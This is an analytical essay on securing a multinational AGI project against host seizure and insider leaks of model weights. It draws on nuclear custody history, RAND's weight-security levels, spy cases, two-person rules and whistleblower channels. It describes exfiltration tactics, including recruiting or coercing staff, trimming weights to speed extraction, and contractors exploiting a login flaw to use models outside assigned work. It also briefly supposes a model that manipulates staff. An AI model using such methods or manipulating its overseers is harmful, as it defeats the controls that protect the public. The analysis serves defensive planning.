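When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with 176 long-range missiles and several dozen bombers. Moscow kept the launch codes. An agreement that month said that Russia's president would decide on any use together with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the other three states with strategic weapons on their soil. But Russia needed no code from Ukraine to launch, so the requirement for Ukraine's consent rested only on Russia's promise.

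Ukraine had more means of defeating the controls than any NATO host. It claimed administrative control of the missile forces in 1992, pressed their officers to swear loyalty to it, and had a factory that built some of the missiles. Estimates of how long it would have needed to gain full control ran to about a year or a year and a half. Even with full control, Ukraine would have had missiles that were designed to reach the United States and were hard to aim at nearer targets in Russia, and it had no industry for maintaining the warheads.

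In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give the weapons up in return for reactor fuel, other compensation and security assurances. The last warheads left in 1996. The talks had taken about two years, longer than those estimates of how long the controls would last, so the controls alone cannot explain why Ukraine gave the weapons up. Foreign pressure and the expense of keeping an arsenal also mattered. Ukraine also benefited from weapons it could not fire, because other states were willing to compensate it for returning them.

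### What each seizure would have yielded

| Case | Who had physical possession | Who held the codes | What a seizure would have yielded | How long a lock would have held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO bases, 1960 | American custodians, with allied crews close by | Nobody, since there were no coded locks | Working weapons, some already on aircraft | No lock |
| Algeria, 1961 | French soldiers and scientists | Probably nobody | One test device | Probably no lock |
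| Greece and Turkey, 1974 | American custodians on the hosts' bases | American commanders | Weapons for aircraft, and probably for air-defense missiles | Not public; Wiesner expected the 1962 locks to be weak against a state |
| Ukraine, 1991–94 | Forces on Ukrainian soil, with divided loyalties | Moscow | About 1,900 warheads and the missiles for many of them | About 12 to 18 months |
| Incirlik, 2016 | American guards | The United States | About 50 bombs, perhaps with no aircraft to carry them | Estimates run from hours to months |

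A lock that only delays the use of a stolen weapon is useful if somebody can take the weapon back in the meantime. If the owner has a 10% chance each day of recovering a stolen bomb, a lock that holds for 30 days gives the owner a 95.8% chance of recovering it in time. If a host government has the bomb and the daily chance of recovery is only 1%, the same lock gives the owner a 26% chance.

As far as outsiders know, no host government has ever seized an American nuclear weapon. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because the five main host countries have had the weapons for only about 65 years each, or roughly 325 host-years in all. If the chance of a seizure had been 0.9% per host per year, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, nine hosts would have a 56% chance of at least one seizure in ten years. The true rate could be far lower, but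 325 host-years are too few to establish that.

The hosts also depended on the United States, which owned the weapons. It supplied 90% of the Turkish military's equipment in the early 1970s and protected every host against the Soviet Union. In MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, the United States would host the most computers, and the other eight founders would have no comparable leverage over it. NATO's record is therefore better evidence about whether Japan or the Netherlands would seize a data center than about whether the United States would.

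### Keeping possession apart from use

Under NATO nuclear sharing, one government hosts the weapons and another controls their use. An AI project could divide control in a similar way. The host could own the building and supply the electricity, the project's own staff could run the machines, and other countries could hold the keys to the model. A host that seized the site would then be unable to use the model immediately.

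How much this helps depends on whether the site stores the model or runs it. An encrypted backup is like a locked bomb in a vault, while a model in constant use is more like the bombs on alert aircraft in 1960.

Suppose nine countries each host an encrypted copy, and each has a 5% chance of seizing it over the project's life. The chance that at least one does so is 37%. If only one seizure in fifty lets the host use the model, the chance that any host ends up with a usable copy is 0.9%. If instead all nine countries run the model, and a host that seizes a running site extracts the weights half the time, that chance rises to 20%. If only two countries run the model and the other seven store encrypted copies, it is 5.6%.

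This suggests that a project could safely spread its backups widely but should run the model in few countries. The other members would then depend on those hosts for access, and any host could interrupt the service. The project could reduce that dependence by keeping idle computers elsewhere that could take over once enough members approved decryption there.

The project should also apply its locks to every host, as Kennedy did when he required them on nuclear weapons assigned to American forces as well as allied ones. Rules that covered only the smaller members would exempt the member with the most computers.

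Who guards the weapons matters as well as who holds the keys. In 1962, Americans and their allies at some bases were in effect watching each other. A data center could similarly have staff from several countries on every shift, so that the host state would have to remove or deceive foreigners to copy the model. This would protect the model better than a staff made up only of the host's citizens, although foreign technicians can also be bribed or threatened.

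### Why copies of a model are riskier than bombs

Guards who count bombs can tell when one is missing and start looking for it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so guards could not detect the theft of model weights by counting. A host could copy the weights over several months while continuing to cooperate, and the other members might learn of it only when a rival model appeared. Until then, the owner's daily chance of recovery would be zero because nobody would be searching.

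Schlesinger could plan to take the weapons out of Turkey, and Russia could count the warheads returning from Ukraine. But a host that returned the project's computers could have kept a copy of the weights on a few storage drives. Even if inspectors found the drives, they could never be sure there were no others. A project that withdrew from an unreliable host would therefore have to assume that the host had kept a copy of any unencrypted model run there.

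A stolen model is also more useful than a stolen bomb. A government that seized one of the 50 bombs at Incirlik could explode it once. A thief with one copy of a model's weights could make any number of further copies, and keep running and retraining them. Protecting 49 of 50 copies would accomplish very little if the other one were stolen.

The biggest problem, which also limits split keys, is probably that a model must be unlocked to be used. NATO could leave its bombs locked for decades because nobody expected to use them on an ordinary day, but an AI project would build its model for regular use.

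### Why copies of a model are safer than bombs

An encrypted model may be much harder to break into than a locked bomb. A bomb contains everything it needs to explode, so engineers with enough time could try to bypass the lock or take the weapon apart for its nuclear material. An encrypted file doesn't contain its key, which could be on another continent. A common type of cipher has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take about five trillion years on average to find the right one. A seizure would be more likely to succeed through a stolen key, a careless employee or a software flaw, so the project would have to protect against those.

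Owners also lose almost nothing by destroying a threatened copy, as long as they have another elsewhere. If Rocard's account is right, the French scientists had to explode their device in bad weather. Staff at a data center could erase the weights or just turn off the machines, which would soon clear the working memory and leave only the encrypted file.

A power cut like the one at Incirlik would affect an AI project differently. The bombs stayed just as dangerous without electricity, but a data center cannot run a model without power. If restarting required a key from abroad, a host that cut the power would interrupt the service and lock itself out. If the key were stored on site so that the computers could restart by themselves, the host could regain access by turning the power back on. But requiring a key from abroad would involve several governments in every accidental power failure,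 and the project might be tempted to relax the rule.

The need for computers protects a model better against small groups than against a host government. A model can reach its target over the internet, without an aircraft, but running it at a large scale takes many specialized chips. A small group with a stolen copy could run it only at a modest scale unless it rented or seized more machines. A host government that seized a whole data center would get the weights and the machines together, as if Turkey had seized the bombs along with planes built to carry them.

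A project could withhold some of what a host needed. It could keep its best models away from sites with enough spare chips to exploit them, or use chips that stop working without a license from abroad, if reliable ones can be built. It could also stop selling the host replacement parts and newer chips. That would slow most countries. The United States would be the hardest host to restrain this way, because its companies design most of the leading chips.

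## Staff who could leak the weights

A host government could take a shared model without using soldiers if someone on the project's staff copied the weights for it. A leaker needs access to a full, unencrypted copy, a way to move the file out, and a motive. The number of people who have that access depends only partly on how many organizations build AI.

### What a leak takes

RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed about 30 experts on security and AI for its report on protecting model weights. It explains that a thief who has the weights needs little else. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and the thief may be able to work out the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) from the weights themselves. An engineer could memorize the architecture but not the weights, which for a frontier model took up a terabyte or more even then.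 The weights would still fit on a drive the size of a phone.

By 2024, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked to outsiders. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and about a week later it was on the open internet. Mistral, a French company, said the next year that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases the developer had given out the copy that leaked, as an AGI project might give copies to its member states.

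A spy can give an employee a motive to leak the weights. RAND describes how a foreign agent can pose as someone else and choose a story to suit the target. The agent might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a scheme to slow it down. An agent can also persuade an employee to copy one harmless file, then reveal that this was a serious crime and threaten to report it unless the employee copies more. Other agents threaten a target's relatives, or train a candidate for years before they apply for the job. People also leak out of conscience, without any spy.

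### Why the number of people matters most

Suppose everyone with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights within ten years. The figure is invented, and the example assumes that each person decides independently. Five laboratories with 100 such people each would have a combined 39.4% chance of at least one leak, and so would a single project with 500. With 100 people, the single project's chance would be 9.5%, and with 1,000 it would be 63.2%.

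When one person can leak the weights alone, the number of people who could act unilaterally is the number with access, regardless of how many laboratories employ them. A merger helps only if it reduces that number or makes each person less likely to leak.

RAND therefore recommends that a laboratory strictly limit access to the weights to be reasonably safe from its own employees. No more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, no more than 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. The experts disagreed about these limits more than about most other topics. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the "low tens", while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

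### What laboratories have reported since 2024

These limits belong to the third of RAND's five security levels. A laboratory at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Level 3 protects against disgruntled employees and criminal gangs, and level 4 against most ordinary operations by state-sponsored hackers. Level 5 is meant to stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable governments. RAND judged in 2024 that no laboratory could yet reach it.

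Companies do not publicly say where they stand on this scale. *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. If so, some still lacked the defenses that RAND thinks necessary against their own staff.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists more than 100 security controls that the company introduced in May 2025, mainly to stop sophisticated thieves who do not work for a government. Two people must authorize access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems.

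Those protections covered employees only in part. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post, quotes the company's policy at the time. The policy promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded insiders who had that access or could request it, who were the people best placed to leak. According to the post, the policy's "insiders" also do not seem to include the staff of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. A full count of people with access should include anyone who can physically reach the machines.

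Contractors can also gain access they shouldn't have. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few workers at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a login key and were using Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip. Nobody took any weights, but Anthropic learned of the problem only because of the tip.

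Another insider took designs rather than weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. Prosecutors said that for about a year he copied text into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said that a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, which made it look as if he was at work.

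### Klaus Fuchs and borrowed trust

The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a German communist, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a communist, but MI5, the British security service, later gave the report little weight, partly because it came from the Nazi government. Fuchs joined Britain's atomic bomb program in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence.

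At the end of 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with a team of British scientists. American security officers accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. By August 1944 he was at Los Alamos, where fences surrounded the laboratory and censors read the mail. He worked on implosion, the hardest part of the plutonium bomb, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the weapon. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed the American design. American codebreakers identified Fuchs that year from old Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he started spying.

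The United States cleared Fuchs without checking him itself. It relied entirely on the British clearance, so its own only looked like a second safeguard, much as five board members might all rely on one report.

Excluding foreigners would not have kept the bomb secret, though. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both American citizens, also passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, apparently without knowing about Fuchs or each other.

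A project run by nine governments would probably need to rely constantly on each other's vetting, because each country's security service knows most about its own citizens. Suppose each country sends 50 people who will have access to the weights. Eight countries vet well enough that each of their people has a 0.05% chance of leaking the weights in ten years, but the ninth vets badly and each of its people has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then 50.5%, compared with 20.2% if the ninth country vetted as well as the others.

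The project could set a common standard and make each country share the evidence behind a clearance, so that other members could judge it themselves. A security service from a second country could also interview the candidate. Governments might resent having a foreign security service investigate their scientists, and an objection to one candidate could turn into a diplomatic quarrel. No standard would help against a government that placed its own agent in the project. That government would supply the evidence for the agent's clearance, so the other members would have to rely on controls inside the building.

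### When two people must agree

The standard control is the two-person rule, under which nobody can handle the weights alone. The table uses the same invented 0.1% chance per person. The last column assumes that any two willing people could find each other and work together.

| People with access | Chance of a leak if one person can act alone | Chance of a leak if two must act together |
|---|---|---|
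| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 26.4% |

The rule cuts the risk about a hundredfold in a group of 20 but by little more than half in a group of 1,000, so the group's size still needs a limit. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because real leakers would have trouble finding partners when approaching the wrong colleague could lead to arrest. But a foreign spy who had recruited two employees separately could introduce them.

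Thieves can also defeat the rule by coercing both people. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the robbers kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part willingly. If a gang had a 1% chance of coercing two employees, the risk for a project with 100 people would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, and vetting would not reduce the added risk.

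The second person must also understand what they are approving. RAND gives the example of a program that reads a single weight, which looks harmless but could copy the whole model if someone ran it enough times. RAND wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them. At level 4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that a thief who had taken over several employees' computers could not propose and approve a change overnight.

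### Compartments and slow exits

The Manhattan Project tried to tell each worker only what the job required. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted the same rule inside Los Alamos, but J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists there had to discuss problems freely. That openness probably sped up the work, but it also let the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs learn about much more than his own calculations. Dividing AI researchers into isolated teams would probably slow their work.

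Most AI researchers do not need to see the weights, though, because they can test and retrain the model through a program that never shows them the file. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of data to take out, such as one gigabyte. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND warns against trusting such figures, because a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only part of the model. It advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. At a tenth of the size, one person would need about eight years, and all 50 people with allowances working together would need two months.

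A slow exit therefore means that a leak one person could otherwise manage alone would take a long time or many accomplices. It does not protect against somebody who can make an authorized copy, for example to set up a new data center. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each such copy. A project that sent copies to nine countries would make these exceptions routinely.

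### Vetting, warning signs and politics

Background checks find only some of the people who might leak. According to Bunn and Sagan, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Many thieves were honest when hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

Colleagues often notice warning signs. In a Defense Department study that RAND cites, they did so in almost 40% of the employee theft cases that led to convictions. But they or their managers may do nothing. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. All his evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and that the army was short of people with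 his skills. Frontier AI researchers are also scarce, so managers may be just as reluctant to report one.

The 1984 murder of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, is the most relevant case for a multinational project. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two Sikh guards shot her, one of them a longtime favorite. Most of the Sikhs in her service were presumably loyal, and a rule that singled them out would have been unjust and politically damaging.

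A project would face the same dilemma if relations with one member country turned hostile. Removing that country's staff might break up the partnership and would punish many innocent people. The project would do better to apply strict controls to everyone from the start, so that it never had to choose between trusting all of a country's staff and expelling them all.

### When more guards make a place less safe

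After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make the plants less secure. An extra guard may be a thief or saboteur, or may introduce a weakness that disables the other defenses. Guards may also become less careful because each relies on the others. Managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

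Guards are themselves a danger. In one database cited by Bunn and Sagan, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Extra guards can raise the risk of theft even if none of them slacks off. Suppose that each year outsiders have a 1% chance of attempting a theft, and each guard has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights alone. Each guard also has an independent 50% chance of stopping an outside attempt. The yearly risk of a theft is 0.60% with one guard, 0.42% with three, and 0.61% with six. Six guards are slightly worse than one because the five extra guards add more risk of insider theft than they remove from outside attempts.

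Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and kept adding guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested further ways extra guards could backfire, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited some evidence of such effects at American nuclear plants after the 2001 attacks led to tighter security. But he pointed out that these arguments, like Sagan's, prove only that managers must think carefully about numbers, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

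Both points seem right, and the example suggests how to reconcile them. The sixth guard does harm because any one guard can steal without help. If guards could patrol the building but never reach the unencrypted weights, each new guard would only reduce the risk. An AI project should therefore ask whether a new reviewer, auditor or guard needs access to the weights or only to the records of who used them.

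RAND has a partial answer to the problem of guards or teams relying on each other. It calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Testers attack each layer separately. If any layer fails, the laboratory must treat its whole system as having failed, so no team can excuse a weak layer by pointing to the others.

### Whether a merger would leave fewer people with access

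Merging five laboratories could reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Each laboratory now needs its own engineers to train, store and run its models, and a single project could do that work with one team. If 100 people could replace 500, the chance of a leak in the earlier example would fall from 39.4% to 9.5%.

Nine member states could easily reverse this gain. If a central team of 100 had access and each state added 45 people at its own site, the total would pass 500. Filling one post around the clock takes more than four people, so 45 would cover only about ten posts. Many of the 45 would be guards and technicians with no part in research.

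These totals assume that every member's site runs the model. Guards at a site that only stores an encrypted backup couldn't steal anything useful by themselves, so the number of people with access depends much more on how many sites run the model than on how many members there are.

National staff would also come and go. If governments sent people for two-year postings, 100 posts would employ 500 people over ten years. The risk of admitting someone who already intends to spy, as Fuchs did when he joined Los Alamos, depends more on how many people ever work on the project than on how many are there on a given day. Longer postings would reduce that total, but would also give spies more time and foreign governments more chances to recruit staff.

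Some staff would be vulnerable to pressure from their own governments to leak the weights. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign government acting in secret, but warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations at home. An engineer at a data center in such a country might have to choose between the project's rules and the safety of relatives. The project could limit hosting to countries whose courts have a record of restraining their intelligence services, though that would exclude some members.

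## Insiders who act from conscience

Some staff might defy a project because they thought it was doing wrong, without working for a foreign government. They could refuse an order, report their concerns through official channels, warn the public, or give the technology to outsiders. The motive may be the same each time, but one person can do far more damage with some of these acts than with others.

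| Act | Case | What one person can bring about alone | Can others correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or stopping | Arkhipov (1962), Rotblat (1944) | A pause, if nobody else can do the job | Usually |
| Warning through official channels | Petrov (1983) | Nothing, unless someone in authority acts on it | Yes |
| Warning the public | Ellsberg (1971) | Public scrutiny of secret decisions | Partly, since they can answer the claims but not withdraw them |
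| Releasing the technology | Hall (1944) | A rival that can build it sooner | No |

### Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact for two days, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun.

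The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on board. In his recollection, which Mozgovoi published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky threatened to "blast them now" but controlled himself. After consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, he decided to surface. In Peace News's retelling, Savitsky needed both men's consent to fire, and Arkhipov refused.

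Other witnesses say the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced. An American plane flew low overhead, shining a searchlight and firing tracer bullets nearby. Savitsky believed he was under attack and ordered the crew to make an emergency dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer with bulky equipment got stuck in the narrow stairway, causing a delay. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, and told the captain to stop.

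The accounts conflict about how close Savitsky came to firing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the National Security Archive that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, remembered that preparations had begun and Arkhipov had to stop them. Neither man witnessed what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his only known public account, given in 1997, does not mention his own part.

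Arkhipov did not defy his orders in any of these versions. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Nobody had holed B-59, so Savitsky was the one about to exceed his instructions. Arkhipov could stop him because he had seen the evidence himself and was senior enough for the captain to listen. An AI project could try to arrange both conditions in advance.

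### Petrov and the false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base when its computers reported five American missiles. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he says the alert seemed suspiciously clear because it had passed all of its nearly 30 checks, and radar operators had told him they saw no missiles. His instructions were to rely on the computers, but he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He thought the odds that the alarm was false were 50-50. He believes any of his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey, would have passed the alarm on.

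It is doubtful how much depended on Petrov. According to the BBC, the Soviets would almost certainly have struck back if their leaders had believed the alarm. Some specialists in Soviet nuclear forces disagree, because several levels of command above him would also have assessed the alarm. Soviet plans at the time probably also called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

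If the specialists are right, Petrov's decision mattered less than its reputation suggests, but it was also easier to justify. Had the attack been real, his report would have left the leaders less time to prepare, but they could still have retaliated. When the odds are even, it makes sense to risk the mistake that others can still correct. Petrov also told headquarters openly what he thought and left the decision to others.

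### Rotblat's departure and Hall's leak

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said over dinner at Los Alamos that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. One of the guests was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to keep Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, recalls feeling betrayed, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up their project, he asked to leave.

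Security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could easily disprove the details in their thick file, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's resignation harmed nobody, but it did not slow the project. According to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the work went on at the same pace even after Hitler's defeat. Other physicists could do Rotblat's job, and secrecy kept his colleagues from hearing his objection. He had more influence later, when he could speak publicly and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to discuss the nuclear danger.

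Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, heard reports of a similar remark by Groves, according to Gusterson (2023). He contacted the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* quotes a 1997 statement in which Hall wrote that he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He wrote that he had planned only "a brief encounter" to tell the Soviets that the project existed, "but it was not to be". He did not admit to any specific act of espionage. His biographers, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, say he gave a friend a written description of implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb, to take to a Soviet officer.

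Hall's motives may have been less clear than he remembered. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) is suspicious of an explanation Hall gave more than fifty years later, and thinks the confidence of a brilliant teenager also played a part.

### What Hall's leak changed

Gusterson writes that information from Hall and Klaus Fuchs probably brought the first Soviet nuclear test forward by about two years. Wellerstein thinks any such figure is hard to establish, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the information and repeated the work themselves. Making the plutonium and enriched uranium was also most of the job, and spies helped less with that.

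People disagree even more about whether the leak did good. The journalist David Lindorff argues that Hall and Fuchs made the world safer by ending the American monopoly and creating a balance of terror, according to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024). But according to an article from the Federation of American Scientists, the West turned out to have little wish to exploit its monopoly, let alone start a preventive war. If so, Hall helped prevent something that was unlikely to happen. He could not have known that in 1944, though, and we cannot know what would have happened if the monopoly had lasted longer.

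*Morton Sobell, Soviet espionage and Cold War mysteries* (Flanders, 2008) quotes a memoir by Hall's wife, in which Hall tells her that he would not have had the stomach to share the information if he had understood Stalin's dictatorship, though he still thought his decision had proved right. Colleagues might have corrected his view of Stalin if he had been able to discuss his plan with them, but a person who intends to leak a secret can hardly ask others for their opinions first.

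### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, released information about decisions, not about how to build anything. He copied a secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War, which showed that successive governments had misled the public. After failing to interest senators in it, he gave most of it to the *New York Times*, withholding the volumes on peace negotiations. The *Times* began publishing it in June 1971. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

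*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues discuss the leak as a case of beneficial unilateral action. They usually advise treating other people's restraint as a warning. A reader commenting on the essay argues that this advice did not fit the leak, because most of the people who could have leaked the papers and did not were involved in what the papers exposed, so their silence was weak evidence about the public interest.

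Rotblat gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed at Los Alamos. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. Most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. An engineer in an AI project could reasonably give little weight to the silence of colleagues with similar motives.

Hall could have argued the same, though, so the argument cannot by itself justify a leak. What Ellsberg released matters more. Readers of the Pentagon Papers learned how governments had made decisions and could then vote or protest, but they gained no new ability to harm anyone. Staff at an AI project could likewise reveal that the director had overruled the safety authority, while withholding anything that would help someone build or run a model.

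### Why a refusal is safer than a release

The unilateralist's curse applies to insiders who act from conscience. Suppose a project has 500 technical staff, and in any week each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that conscience requires them to act. On average, about five such mistakes would occur during a ten-week training run.

If staff can only stop the run for an hour while somebody senior reviews their reasons, five mistakes delay the project by five hours. If each can publish the weights, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will, and one release is enough to make them public. The invented error rate is far too high for a real leak, but the comparison holds whatever the error rate.

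A refusal, unlike a release, also leaves the decision with other people. They can overrule a mistaken refusal, but they can easily overrule a justified one too. Suppose an order needs one engineer to carry it out, and each engineer judges it with the same error rates as in the earlier example. A director who meets a refusal can ask another engineer, which recreates the unilateralist's curse. With only two engineers to ask, harmful orders would go ahead 29.2% of the time and good ones 97.5%.

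A better rule would send the order to the safety authority as soon as one engineer refused on safety grounds. If the authority were a board of five members who judged independently and decided by majority, fewer harmful orders would go ahead (18.5%) and more good ones would (99.5%).

### When refusals go wrong

An engineer who refuses an order to shut down a dangerous model because hospitals rely on it is keeping the model running, so the refusal counts as a release act. The right to refuse should therefore cover orders to train or deploy a model or to remove a safeguard, but not orders to halt.

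Refusing can also be disastrous when time is short. If another country's AI were attacking power grids, an engineer who blocked a defensive system for a day might do more harm than the system would. Staff could use refusals to win a quarrel over strategy. At OpenAI in 2023, an employee revolt reversed a decision the board had the legal power to make.

A less visible drawback of resignation is that the people most likely to resign are often also the most likely to raise an alarm. Suppose a team of twenty includes ten cautious people, who would each report a hidden danger 20% of the time, and ten others who would each do so 2% of the time. The chance that somebody reports it is 91%. If the cautious ten resign and the project replaces them with people like the rest, the chance falls to 33%. Someone in Rotblat's position today might protect more people by staying, if anybody would listen.

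### Why a single project raises the stakes

Engineers who refuse to build something could accomplish more in a single project than in one of several laboratories, because no competitor could lawfully build it instead.

But they would give up more by refusing, since anyone who resigned would have to leave frontier research altogether. Rotblat moved into medical physics because it would clearly benefit people, but few employees will want to change careers for a protest that nobody hears about.

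Insiders who quit might also be unable to explain why. While a company can sue former employees for revealing its secrets, a government can imprison them. If the project's safety problems were classified, an engineer who described them to a journalist could face prosecution under the same law as Ellsberg, even if the description didn't help anyone build anything.

The leaders could also gain control of the channel staff use to report concerns. Suppose they have a 20% chance of controlling any given channel, for example by choosing who runs it. If there is only one, a warning has a 20% chance of being suppressed. With three independent channels, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. An international project could let staff report to the safety authority, to an inspector from another country, or to a committee of any member's legislature. The channels would not be independent if the director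 appointed the people who run all three.

Once loyal AI workers could replace any engineer who refused, human refusals would remain useful only if the rules required a human to approve the most dangerous steps.

### A channel that has to answer

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for a government AGI project, based on those at several American agencies. Some agencies' channels only make sure that leaders hear about a disagreement, and hardly require them to respond. She wants a process that must try to resolve the disagreement, like the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for engineers who disagree about safety. At the Commission, a panel of three reviews the case, ideally people who understand the technical question and work outside the dissenter's chain of command.

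In her version, members of the project's internal audit team could sit on the panel. The dissenter could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case. Anonymity matters because fear of retaliation has kept people from using such channels, and retaliation has occasionally happened even where agencies forbid it. In a small team, though, colleagues might easily guess who had raised a technical point that only two people understood.

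Urgent warnings need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In early July 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what one of their teams had seen its agents doing in May, so warnings sent by a fast route would also need an explanation that people outside the team can follow.

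To use the emergency stop in her plan, a worker would contact one designated person, who would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production line stop the line. She recognizes that a saboteur could abuse the emergency stop. Letting staff only request a pause would be safer against sabotage but slower if a model became dangerous within minutes.

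### What the law protects

Hastings-Woodhouse finds it unclear whether American law would protect people who used such a channel. The government office that handles whistleblower complaints calls the question "untested". Contractors are protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but such a danger is hard to prove for a system nobody has built before, especially when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

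California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar weakness. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe to a manager, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report each month on their response. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. It does not cover disclosures to the press.

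Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover AI workers nationwide, including contractors. A national law would matter more than a state one for a single project, since California could not easily regulate a federal laboratory. An international project might escape both, because bodies such as CERN are largely immune from their host countries' courts. Its founding treaty would have to protect whistleblowers itself and name an independent tribunal to hear their complaints.

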